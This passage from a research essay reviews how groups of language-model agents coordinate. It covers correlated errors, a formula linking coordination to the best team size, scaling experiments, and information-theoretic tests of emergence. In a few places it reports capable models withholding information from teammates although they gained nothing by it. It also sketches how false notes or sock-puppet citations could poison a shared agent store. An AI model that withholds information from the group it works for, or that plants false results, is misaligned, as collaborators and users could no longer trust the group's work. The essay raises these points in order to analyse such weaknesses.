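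These studies used older models, but newer models will not necessarily be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Trammell thinks a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, but he suggests that training could eventually make a group of AI agents more varied than a human team.

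A group can also fail to pick the right answer even when one of its members has it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

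If someone can check the answers quickly, the group needs only one member to be right, so more attempts are useful even if most fail. Mathematicians can run a proof through a checking program, and programmers can run tests on code. For legal advice or a business forecast, there may be no quick check, and the number of agents that agree is then a poor guide to whether they are right. In Kohli's main test, the nine models were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on about 9% of them.

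Someone assembling a group of agents could run a small pilot to measure how much independent information each new agent adds before paying for more. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) proposes this approach, using a fitted curve whose shape indicates whether the group is close to a ceiling or would still benefit from more members.

### Competence and coordination

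Averaging answers makes little use of the fact that agents have different skills. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, offer a theory of groups that divide the work. The third of these Google DeepMind researchers is Shane Legg, who proposed the test for minimal AGI. Their model covers firms whose workers can be humans, AI agents or both, and separates two abilities:

- **Competence** is how well workers do the tasks themselves. Higher competence increases a firm's output per worker by the same proportion at every size.
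- **Coordination** is how well they work with others. It determines what happens to output per worker as the firm grows.

In their main example, a firm with *m* workers, competence *L* and average coordination *y* has an output per worker of

*L* × e^(φ*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^*y* × 1/(1 + *m*)

The second factor is the benefit of dividing the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The size of this benefit depends on φ (phi). The third factor is what workers gain by building on each other's results, and the last is what they lose by splitting their attention among more colleagues. The product of the last two factors is (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1), which shrinks as the firm grows if *y* is below 1.

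To find the best size, take the logarithm of the formula and see how it changes as *m* increases. The rate of change is

φ/(1 + *m*)² − (1 − *y*)/(1 + *m*)

Output per worker peaks where this is zero, which gives

best size = φ/(1 − *y*) − 1

Competence has dropped out, so in this model better workers do not justify a larger firm. Imas and colleagues set φ to 1.75, with these results:

| Coordination, *y* | Best size | Output per worker at that size, if *L* = 1 |
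|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.96 | About 43 | 4.8 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| Exactly 1 | No limit | Approaches 5.8 but never reaches it |
| Above 1 | No limit | Grows without limit |

The same increase in *y* raises the best group size more when *y* is closer to 1. An increase from 0.75 to 0.79 raises the best size from six to about seven, but an increase from 0.95 to 0.99 raises it from 34 to 174.

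The best size for a firm is the one with the highest output per worker. At a coordination of 0.75, one firm of 100 workers with competence 1 would produce about 178 units, while sixteen separate firms of six would produce about 264 units with four fewer workers. A larger firm still produces more in total than a smaller one, so this formula never makes an extra worker harmful. In practice, an additional agent can be harmful, for example if it overwrites the others' work.

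### Coders, writers and coordinators

Imas and colleagues illustrate competence with a product that needs both code and written documentation. A coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. The firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills:

*L* = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

This average gives more weight to the weaker skill, because good code with terrible documentation makes a poor product. A coder alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer alone. A firm with equal numbers of both has an average of 5 in each skill, so its competence is 2 / (1/5 + 1/5) = 5.

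Both groups have a coordination of 0.75, so the best size for each is six. Six coders produce 5.0 units each, and twelve would produce no more per person. Three coders and three writers produce 13.8 units each, although no individual is any better. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". This part of the theory best supports the expectation of a patchwork AGI, because members with complementary skills reach a level together that none of them reaches alone.

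A worker can also be valuable to a group without being good at any of its tasks. The example includes coordinators, who have a skill of 1 in both coding and writing but a coordination of 0.97. A coordinator working alone would produce about 2.3 units, and tests that score each agent separately would rank it last. But adding one to a team of three coders and three writers raises the team's total output from 82.7 to 91.0, even though it lowers the team's competence from 5 to 4.4.

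### Four regimes

The model distinguishes four regimes of advanced AI. In the example, the human averages are 1.69 for competence and 0.78 for coordination.

| Regime | Competence | Coordination | AI in the example | Best number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average, but not above the best human at every task | At least the human average, but below 1 | Skills 1.69, *y* = 0.78 | About 7 |
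| Supercompetent | Above every human at every task | 1 or below | Skills 12, *y* = 0.78 | About 7 |
| Supercooperative | Not above the best human at every task | Above 1 | Skills 1.69, *y* = 1.60 | No limit |
| Superintelligent | Above every human at every task | Above 1, and above every human | Skills 12, *y* = 1.05 | No limit |

In this example, minimal AGI means an AI that matches the average person working alone, which differs from Legg's earlier test. Seven copies produce about 4.9 units each, little more than a third of what each member of the mixed human team produces. Every copy has the same skills, so grouping them does not make them more competent.

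Making the AI supercompetent raises output to 35.2 units per copy, but the best group still has about seven copies. Making it supercooperative can change the best size. When coordination is below 1, firms stay limited in size, and a growing market adds more of them. When it is above 1, a larger firm can always produce more cheaply, so in a very large market nearly all production moves to one enormous firm of AI agents. Imas and colleagues note that regulation, competition between AI providers and limited computing capacity would probably prevent this in practice. If coordination improved still further, the firm could shrink, because fewer agents could supply everything customers wanted.

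That enormous firm would have a single owner, so it would not be an internet of agents. The "Coasean singularity" is about dealings between firms, while Imas and colleagues describe how cooperation inside a firm could improve. If agents become better at both, the outcome depends on which improves faster, and a network that divides work well could end up inside one company.

### What the model assumes

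Imas and colleagues describe the formula as somewhat ad hoc, and they chose the value of φ to make the example concrete. If φ were 1, the best size at a coordination of 0.75 would be three instead of six. Their result about the threshold is more general, requiring only that the output of very large firms grows roughly as a power of their size, with an exponent that can be above or below 1.

Some of the other assumptions matter more for an internet of agents:

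- There is only one type of AI. The model lets humans combine different skills but leaves out specialised AI agents, and so any patchwork AGI.
- Coordination is an average across the members, so one dishonest agent in a large group hardly changes it. In an open network, a single false result could spoil everyone's work.
- Coordination is a property of the workers, whatever rules they follow. In the fishing simulation, however, identical agents cooperated better once they used the Ripple Effect Protocol.
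- Changes in competence do not affect coordination. A more capable agent might also write clearer instructions, or need less help from others.

Nobody has yet measured *y* well for AI agents. Imas and colleagues cite an early estimate that a team's output grows as its size to the power of 0.48 to 0.68, but note that the estimate omits the value of finishing sooner. If *y* were in that range and φ were 1.75, the best group would have between two and five agents. Imas and colleagues want new benchmarks to measure how output changes with the number of identical copies when each copy has the same computing power. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which new agents mostly repeat each other's work.

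### Whether copies of one model could escape the human limits

Imas and colleagues give three reasons why human organisations stop benefiting from growth: people have limited attention and memory, lose information when they hand work over, and have their own careers to think about. Copies of one model might avoid much of this because they start out identical, can pass on a complete working record instead of a summary, and can all have the same objective. Trammell adds that new copies don't need years of education, and that AIs working as researchers would presumably not leave to found a competitor.

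Copies might also learn to organise themselves. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he had expected people to have to design teams of agents carefully, much as they build a company. By October 2026 he had concluded that AI can learn to organise work too. He is a management researcher, but this is his judgment from using the systems, and he doesn't present measurements of how output changes with group size.

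However, sharing a complete record works only while the record is short. The philosopher Toby Ord considers ten agents that can each read about a million tokens (small pieces of text) at once and that each write 900,000. None can read everything the others have written, so they have to exchange summaries, as people do. Ord points out that an agent working alone for that long would also have to summarise its own earlier work, so it is unclear how much worse off the group is.

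Training agents to work together is also difficult. According to Imas and colleagues, OpenAI researchers have found that agents trained as a group easily settle into working independently. This fits Ngo's earlier point that an agent learning to cooperate may at first lower the group's reward.

Copies are easy to coordinate because they are similar, but this also means they make similar errors. A company could give its copies different training or instructions, but they would then have less in common and might understand each other less well. Trammell expects a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together when AIs replace humans. He still expects a limit on that number, which better tools would have to keep raising.

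The reasons for optimism are also weaker for an open network than for copies of an agent run by one company. A hospital's agent cannot send its full working record to an insurer's agent, because the record contains other patients' data. The insurer may also want to pay for less treatment than the hospital recommends. Even if both agents run on the same model, they could still face the problems with handovers and conflicting interests that limit human organisations.

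## What experiments show about adding agents

Experiments on groups of AI agents reach very different conclusions, partly because researchers hold different things equal when they compare a group with a single agent. Suppose one agent works on a program for six hours, and ten agents work together on the same program for six hours. If the ten get further, a customer with a deadline has good reason to use them. But the ten have done sixty hours of work in total, so the result doesn't show that they would beat one agent working for sixty hours.

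Researchers can compare a group with a single agent by giving both the same time, the same number of steps, or the same token budget, which limits how much text the models may read and write. Groups usually look best when given the same time, because they use far more computing. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, the multi-agent set-up of Claude Research, an Anthropic product, uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as a simple chat.

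Giving a single agent and a group the same token budget is a better test of whether the group adds anything besides more computing, but it can hide a real advantage of groups. Epoch AI points out that to use as many tokens as a group, one agent would have to work with longer texts than models can handle. So splitting the work may be the only way to make good use of a large token budget.

### A thousand agents and a six-hour deadline

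*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with the most agents. Groups of up to 1,024 agents had six hours to rebuild an existing program, regardless of group size. The agents could run the original but could not read its code or use the internet. Hidden tests measured how much of its behaviour they had reproduced. The Microsoft researchers chose the five hardest of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, a software benchmark. These included pandoc, which converts documents between formats, and FFmpeg, a video program with 1.5 million lines of code. Every agent ran on the model GPT-5.6-sol.

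There was no orchestrator. Each agent looked for something the new program could not yet do and claimed that part on a shared board. The agent then wrote the code, compared the output with the original program's, and merged its work into a common version. Agents also posted short notes on what they had confirmed and which approaches had failed, and messaged each other directly when two were about to change the same thing. The method resembles the shared folder in the financial report example, with direct messages added to settle conflicts.

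Across the five programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. The researchers tried 1,024 agents only on pandoc, where one agent passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 passed 50.9% and 1,024 passed 55.1%. Larger groups were also faster. The group of 128 had passed 30% of the pandoc tests after half an hour, the group of 32 after an hour and the group of eight after an hour and a half. The single agent had not reached 30% after two hours.

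These gains took a lot of agent time. The agents started one at a time, every 30 seconds in the first hour and every three seconds after that, so the group of 1,024 had about 4,800 agent-hours available, compared with six for the single agent. Going from 128 agents to 1,024 provided about seven times as many agent-hours and raised the pandoc score by four percentage points. Zhan and colleagues kept the single agent working for the full six hours by prompting it to continue whenever it tried to stop. They did not test how far it would get in a month, roughly the time it would need to match the agent-hours of the group of 128.

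The experiment is therefore good evidence that a group can write a large program sooner than one agent could, and that more than a thousand agents can work together without an orchestrator. But it doesn't show that a group can do something one agent never could. The task also suited a group unusually well, because any agent could check its own work at any time by running the original program.

### The same groups on different tasks

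Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, held the number of steps equal and varied the task. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with a single agent and with four kinds of group:

- **Independent** agents worked separately, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised** groups had an orchestrator that assigned the work and checked the results.
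- **Decentralised** groups debated as peers until they reached a consensus.
- **Hybrid** groups had an orchestrator and also let the other agents exchange messages.

The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over the models, for five of the benchmarks.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | About 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
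| Web research | 31.8% | About 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | About 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On financial analysis, the centralised groups solved 81% more tasks than single agents did. On crafting, the independent groups solved 70% fewer. On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, the independent groups did about as well as a single agent, and the centralised groups did worse. Averaged over all six benchmarks and all kinds of group, using a group had almost no effect (−0.3%).

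The agents' logs help explain the two extremes. In the financial tasks, a single agent searched the news and then the company's filings, then followed up a few leads one at a time. In a centralised group, one agent covered regulation and news, a second read the filings, and a third assessed the company's operations. None of them needed the others' results to start, and the orchestrator combined what they found.

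One agent can craft a diorite wall in Minecraft in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks of diorite on the grid, and crafting the wall. The centralised groups assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were pointless, since looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The groups spent much of their budget on messages about the task.

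It is unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues gave both sides the same maximum number of steps and say the reasoning tokens were matched too. But they also report that single agents and centralised groups solved almost the same share of tasks overall (46.6% and 46.3%), while single agents had about three times as many successes per token. Both results can be true only if the centralised groups used about three times as many tokens. That would make the groups' losses on crafting look worse, and would leave open how much of their gain on financial analysis came from extra computing.

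Independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times in centralised groups. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how often agents failed. Independent agents left 63.0% of tasks unsolved, 1.18 times the 53.4% that single agents left unsolved.

The best-supported pattern in the data is that groups help less when a single agent already does well. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. This rule correctly predicted the effect of using a group in 94% of the cases that the researchers used to check it. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the latest version of the study, describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle. The office tasks were an exception, as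 single agents solved 62.9% of them and decentralised groups still did slightly better.

### What happens at an equal token budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent the same total number of thinking tokens as a group of agents had to divide among themselves. The questions required several facts in sequence, such as a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then the mayor of that town. The table gives the average share of correct answers over four models and two sets of questions, for the single agent and three of the five group designs.

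| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Agents in sequence | Debate | Separate attempts, with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, the groups were ahead, but this means little because the models hardly reason at all at that length. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent was ahead of every group. With 10,000, most of the groups had caught up, but none had overtaken it. The apparent benefit of teamwork may therefore often come from more thinking.

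Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that agents in a group pass on after reading *C*. A result called the data processing inequality then gives

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much information one thing carries about another. A summary of a document cannot contain information about the answer that the document lacked. An ideal reader with the full document could always write the same summary and reason from it, so that reader would do at least as well as one who sees only the summary.

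The argument assumes an ideal reader, but real models can miss or misread things in a long text. To see how much this matters, Tran and Kiela corrupted the text given to one model, Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the agents in sequence. At 70%, the agents in sequence did clearly better, perhaps because working in separate steps helped them filter out the noise. Adding irrelevant sentences did not give them the lead.

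The argument also assumes that one agent can have all of *C*. This is often false in an open network, because owners such as the hospital and the insurer must keep some records to themselves. For a task that needs both sets of records, the inequality is no reason to prefer one agent.

Even where the group scored lower than the single agent, it often correctly answered questions that the single agent got wrong. With 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 389 of 1,175 questions correctly as a single agent and 337 as a sequence of agents, but the sequence got 72 questions right that the single agent got wrong. Always choosing the right answer when only one of the two had it would have given 461 correct answers. As with the models that voted on Colombian law, the difficulty is recognising the right answer when the two disagree.

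### Paying ten times as much

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared accuracy with cost in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, without equalising token budgets. They tested six systems that automatically design a group of agents for a task, for example by generating many arrangements and keeping those that score well. For comparison, they ran one model five times and took the most common answer. On graduate-level science questions, software repair and web research, this vote was usually at least as accurate as the designed groups, often at less than a tenth of the cost.

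The groups did noticeably better only on very difficult mathematics, and only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two strongest models in the study. This is hard to reconcile with the 45% rule. A stronger model leaves a group less room for improvement, but it may also be better at managing a complicated arrangement of agents.

The comparison depends partly on what counts as one agent. Jwalapuram and colleagues treat five separate runs and a vote as a single agent, while Tran and Kiela treat separate attempts followed by a judge's choice as a group. If the five runs and the vote also count as a group, the study by Jwalapuram and colleagues shows that a simple group beats a complicated one at a lower price.

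To give groups a better chance, Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote 588 problems that divide naturally into parts. Each contains a month of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' trades. The task is to work out when each investor could have reached a certain profit and who got there first. Relative to their cost, the automatically designed groups still did not beat the simple vote. A group designed by people did beat it, except with the weakest model, GPT-4o. In that group, one agent identified the structure of the problem, others looked up the prices and did the calculations for each investor, and ordinary code assigned the work and picked out the investor who got there first.

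The automatic designs often contained agents with different titles that did the same job, and many were little more than repeated attempts by one model. Their failure is therefore better evidence of problems with how these groups were put together than of problems with groups in general.

### Sharing notes scales better than debate

Debate becomes expensive as a group grows, because every agent reads what every other agent wrote. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the total number of turns *T* that a group of *n* agents took:

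*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, eight agents would take about 20 times as many turns as one. Kim and colleagues conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent in a group of more than three or four has too little left for its own reasoning.

Agents can avoid much of this overhead by communicating through a shared store. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ScaleMAS, a system in which agents never address each other. An agent publishes each finished piece of work to the store as a short message, with links to any earlier messages it relied on. Other agents can search the store or follow the links. A search returns only a small number of messages, however many the store contains.

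The ranking works much like that of a web search engine. Each message's score is

score = citation weight + relevance

where relevance is 1 for the message that best matches the words of the search. The citation weight starts at zero. Each time a new message cites an older one, the older one's weight moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and all weights fade over time. If the fraction were one half, two citations in quick succession would raise the weight from 0 to 0.5 and then to about 0.75. Agents therefore see first what other agents have found useful, although nobody has formally judged its quality.

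Qi and colleagues tested the system with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on several tasks. One task, which they designed themselves, had agents search software documentation for 20 hidden contradictions.

| Task | 1 agent | 16 agents | 128 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 38.1% | 65.3% | Not reported |
| Mathematical proofs | 24.0% | 56.0% | Just under 60% |
| Finding contradictions | 4.1% | 29.4% | 50.9% |

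Nearly all the improvement on proofs came from the first 16 agents, and scores on software repair stopped rising after eight. But every doubling of the group still helped on contradictions at 128 agents.

Debate did much worse. On web research, its token use rose from 5.6 million per question with two agents to 48.5 million with sixteen, but its accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%. Debate never found more than 7% of the contradictions. The gap between debate and the shared store was smaller with a stronger model, Claude-5-Sonnet. At about 3.5 million tokens per web research question, eight agents scored 79.8% with the shared store and 73.0% with debate, and four agents working separately scored 72.0%.

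Agents that shared a store also repeated less of each other's work. On web research with the small model, a single agent averaged 304 turns, while each member of a group of eight averaged 205. The group therefore took 5.4 times as many turns as one agent, far below the 20 times that the earlier formula implies. In 9% of correct answers from groups of two and 24% from groups of eight, the answering agent relied on a key document that another agent had found and that it had never opened itself.

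About half of the gain from a shared message store came from letting each agent search its own messages, which involves no teamwork. Four agents scored 55.1% on web research with the shared store, 46.8% when each could search only its own messages, and 38.0% with no store.

Qi and colleagues compared different kinds of group at equal token budgets and found that sharing notes works better than debate. They did not let a single agent work eight or sixteen times as long, so their results do not show whether a group with shared notes would beat one agent with the same total budget.

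A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), agents working on the same question wrote notes on what they had tried and could request details from a teammate's notes. One agent running on DeepSeek-v4-Flash answered 56.2% of a set of difficult web research questions, and two agents that shared notes answered 71.2%. Two agents under a planner that merged their results only at the end answered 59.0%, so an extra agent alone made little difference. Each agent had the same budget, so each pair could do about twice as much work as the single agent. Here too, a group helped even though a single agent already scored above 45%.

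### How groups fail

Early attempts to explain why groups disappoint concentrated on individual mistakes. Cemri and colleagues identified 14 types of failure in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Kim and colleagues describe three broad categories in that work, which can be illustrated with the financial report from earlier sections:

- **Specification failures** begin with the instructions or the design of the group. The orchestrator might ask for "recent filings" without saying which years it needs.
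- **Misalignment between agents** occurs when members work at cross purposes. Two agents might use different financial years without noticing.
- **Verification failures** occur when nobody checks the work properly, and a wrong revenue figure ends up in the finished report.

Kim and colleagues later measured how much a group's organisation affects such mistakes. Forgetting or omitting something already established was one of the most common errors for single agents, at 16% to 25%. A central orchestrator reduced the rate to 8.3%, but it was still 24.1% among independent agents. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, were rare in groups with an orchestrator (1.8%) or with communication between peers (3.2%). The rate was 12.4% in hybrid groups, which had both, so an extra channel of communication can evidently cause more confusion than it prevents.

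Agents in newer systems can repair some failures themselves. In the *Agensh* experiment, several agents rebuilding the PHP programming language approved code written by another agent. A different agent then found a case in which the code gave the wrong result. The group withdrew its approval, the agent that wrote the code fixed it, and the others reviewed it again before merging it.

A group can also keep working when one of its agents fails. When Qi and colleagues added an agent that failed at every step to a ScaleMAS group, the rest did about as well as before, because no other agent was waiting for it. A system that routed everything through one coordinator lost more than half its score when each agent, including the coordinator, missed one step in five.

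More capable models do not reliably cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a test in which agents had instructions to maximise the group's revenue and could help each other without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the smaller o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. A small reward for sharing helped those models, while less competent ones improved when given an explicit procedure. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one working alone.

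### Which tasks gain from more agents

Adding agents helps most when they can work for a long time without needing each other's results, as in financial analysis, web research, searching documents for contradictions, and writing a large program with many separate functions. It helps little, or hurts, when each step depends on the one before or when one agent can easily consider the whole problem at once. Adding agents also helps more when results take little effort to check.

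The best-performing team size may not be the one that uses tokens most efficiently. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. In most cases, teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent. But total token use rose with every increase in team size, so a team of eight used more tokens in total than a team of four. The measurements do not show which team size produced the best application.

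Most of these experiments provide little evidence about patchwork AGI, because the agents in a group usually ran on the same AI model and had the same tools. In their model of competence and coordination, Imas and colleagues found that the largest benefit came from combining workers with different skills, but few experiments have tested this with AI.

Kim and colleagues tested 13 groups that mixed stronger and weaker models. Mixed groups with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up only of the stronger model. Mixed groups of peers scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of the stronger member. But the models differed mainly in overall capability. A better test would combine, say, a model trained on law with one trained on chemistry, on tasks that require both.

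### One owner and one goal

In nearly all of these experiments, one research team ran every agent and gave the whole group one goal. Agents from different developers would have to work out how to cooperate as they went along. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) argues that fixed communication rules are too rigid for the varied situations agents will meet in the open world, and that few benchmarks test whether agents can collaborate without such rules.

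The methods that scaled best also depend on trust. In the *Agensh* experiment, agents had instructions not to retry anything that another agent had recorded as a failure. This saves a lot of time when every agent is honest, but in an open network, a competitor could post one false note and keep a thousand agents away from an approach that works.

ScaleMAS has a similar weakness. It hides the author of every message, so an agent cannot favour sources that have been reliable before. Someone with many accounts could publish a false result from one and cite it from the others until it appeared at the top of every search, much as website owners use networks of fake links to mislead search engines. The faulty agent in Qi and colleagues' test published nothing, which is much easier for a group to withstand than convincing lies.

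## When coordination between agents counts as emergent

Agents sometimes coordinate even though nobody has told them to, and people often call the result "emergent". Emergence means that a group has a property or ability that its members, taken separately, do not have. Writers who apply the word to AI agents may be making any of three claims:

- Nobody designed the coordination.
- The group can do something that no member can do alone.
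- The state of the whole group predicts what the group will do next better than the states of its members do, taken one at a time.

Each claim can be true without the others. People who cut across a lawn wear a path nobody planned, but the path gives them no ability that a single walker lacks. If a bank vault opens only when two employees enter different codes, the pair has an ability neither has alone, but the bank designed it that way. For a patchwork AGI, the claim about ability matters most, because the network has to do things its members cannot. The claim about prediction is the least intuitive, but researchers can measure it.

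### Information that no single part carries

Suppose agents A and B each toss a coin and write down 0 or 1. A lamp is on if the two numbers differ and off if they match. Logicians call this rule "exclusive or".

| A's number | B's number | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Off |
| 0 | 1 | On |
| 1 | 0 | On |
| 1 | 1 | Off |

Anyone who sees only A's number learns nothing about the lamp, because the lamp is on half the time whichever number A has. The same is true of B's number, but anyone who sees both numbers can tell whether the lamp is on. Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the amount we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each number alone carries 0 bits about the lamp, while the pair carries 1 bit. Synergy is information that several parts carry jointly and none of them carries alone.

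If A and B each had a note saying whether the lamp was on, their information would be redundant, since either note would be enough. If only A had a note, the information would be unique to A. A method from 2010, partial information decomposition, divides what two parts tell us about an outcome *Y* into these kinds:

*I*(*A*, *B*; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *A* + unique to *B* + synergistic

As before, *I* measures how much information one thing carries about another. Data give only the information that *A* carries about *Y*, the information that *B* carries, and the information that they carry together. These three quantities are not enough to determine the four unknowns, so researchers have to add a rule. A common one sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of *I*(*A*; *Y*) and *I*(*B*; *Y*).

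The choice of rule can change how much synergy researchers find, even when they agree on every fact. Suppose a payment goes through only if two agents both approve it, and each approves half the time. Their decisions together carry 0.81 bits of information about whether the payment goes through, and either decision alone carries 0.31. By the common rule, 0.31 bits are redundant and 0.50 are synergistic. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, get 0.31 bits of synergy for the same case. Their rule counts as synergy only what someone could reveal about the payment without revealing anything about either agent's decision.

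### A guessing game without messages

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had already looked for synergy in groups of AI agents, using a game that other researchers had devised for people. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't send messages or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

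Agents that all think alike do badly at this game. Suppose ten agents need their guesses to add up to 243. If they all guess 24, the total is 240, too low. If they all move up to 25, the total is 250, too high, and they may go back and forth indefinitely. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so to reach 243, some agents have to stay where they are while others move, for example with seven at 24 and three at 25. Human groups solve the game by settling into different roles.

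In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Making the model's output more random raised the odds, probably because it kept the agents from moving in step. Riedl then ran 600 games with groups of ten, 200 for each of three sets of instructions:

- The plain groups received only the rules.
- In the persona groups, each agent also received a character with a name, an age, a job, a personality and values.
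- In the remaining groups, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

The measure that Riedl calls the practical criterion compares the whole group with its members. Let *V* be the group's error in a round, meaning the total minus the target, and let *X*₁ to *Xₙ* be the members' separate contributions to that error. The score is

*S* = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − [*I*(*X*₁ now; *V* next) + … + *I*(*Xₙ* now; *V* next)]

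Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 unpredictably but alternate between matching and differing, and let *V* be whether they match. *V* in one round then gives 1 bit of information about *V* in the next, while either agent's choice alone gives none, so the score is *S* = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If both agents instead go 0, 1, 0, 1 in step and *V* is their shared choice, *V* predicts the next round perfectly, but so does either agent alone. A perfectly synchronised group therefore gets a negative score, in this case *S* = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

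A positive score does not mean that the whole contains something beyond all its parts. The group's error is only a sum, so anyone who knew all ten guesses could predict the next round at least as well as someone who knew only the error.

Riedl also measured the synergy between pairs of agents and tested how well sets of three predicted the group's error. To rule out false positives, he compared the scores with those from shuffled data and from a model of the game without synergy between agents. The comparison with the model matters because every agent gets the same feedback on the total, and this alone links the group's current state to its future state.

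| | Rules only | Personas | Personas, and thinking about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the whole predict better than the parts taken singly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many groups had members that differed in a stable way? | Fewest | More | Most |
| Do sets of three agents predict the group's error? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the third agent add anything to the best pair? | Slightly | No | No |

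These answers describe the groups in each condition taken together, and the case for synergy comes from pooling hundreds of games. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a statistically significant score on the practical criterion, which is no more than chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

The plain groups also showed synergy, and the statistical evidence for it was strongest in them, but their members did not align with the goal. Synergy alone is therefore not a sign of teamwork. The agents told to think about one another came closest to a team, with steady roles and a predictable group error. Even in their groups, a third agent added no information beyond that from the best pair, so their stability came mostly from aligning with the same goal.

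Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better, and each raised the benefit of the other by 27%. This fits the game, since the agents must be similar enough to aim at the same total but different enough to avoid overshooting it.

Three other large models gave broadly similar results. Agents running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B mostly failed to stop going back and forth, and those running on the reasoning model Qwen3 sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about the group feedback.

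The experiment supports the claim about prediction, but only in one game and with measures that cover two or three agents at a time. It also gives some support to the claim that nobody designed the coordination. Nobody assigned the roles, although the steadiest ones appeared only after Riedl added an instruction. As Riedl says, the experiment does not test whether the group can do something a single agent cannot. A single agent that chose the total could find the target by repeatedly halving the range, so the game is hard only because it splits the guess among ten players.

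### One standard for every claim of emergence

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas proposed that AI researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about the outcome that matters. They apply this to the components inside a language model, to groups of agents, and to people working with an AI. They argue that researchers now use "synergy" and "emergence" too loosely for anyone to compare their claims or properly dispute them. With a numerical criterion, a claim of emergence can at least be shown to be false.

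One of Riedl and Rosas's examples shows what a strong case would look like. In a study of people answering questions with an AI's help, the researchers looked separately at questions the AI could not solve alone. People still did better on these with the AI than without it, including on questions that neither had solved alone, so the AI cannot have supplied those answers. Riedl and Rosas count this as synergy even if the AI only prompted someone to remember a fact. This fits the definition, but it makes the standard easier to meet than the phrase "more than the sum of its parts" might suggest.

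Under this proposal, identical agents in identical situations can carry only redundant information, so they have no synergy until something makes them differ, such as a role or a separate source of data. Redundancy makes a group robust, because the others still have whatever a lost member knew. Synergy lets a group carry more information with the same number of members, but it is fragile. In the lamp example, A's number is useless without B's. An open network would have to cope with such losses, because its agents come and go.

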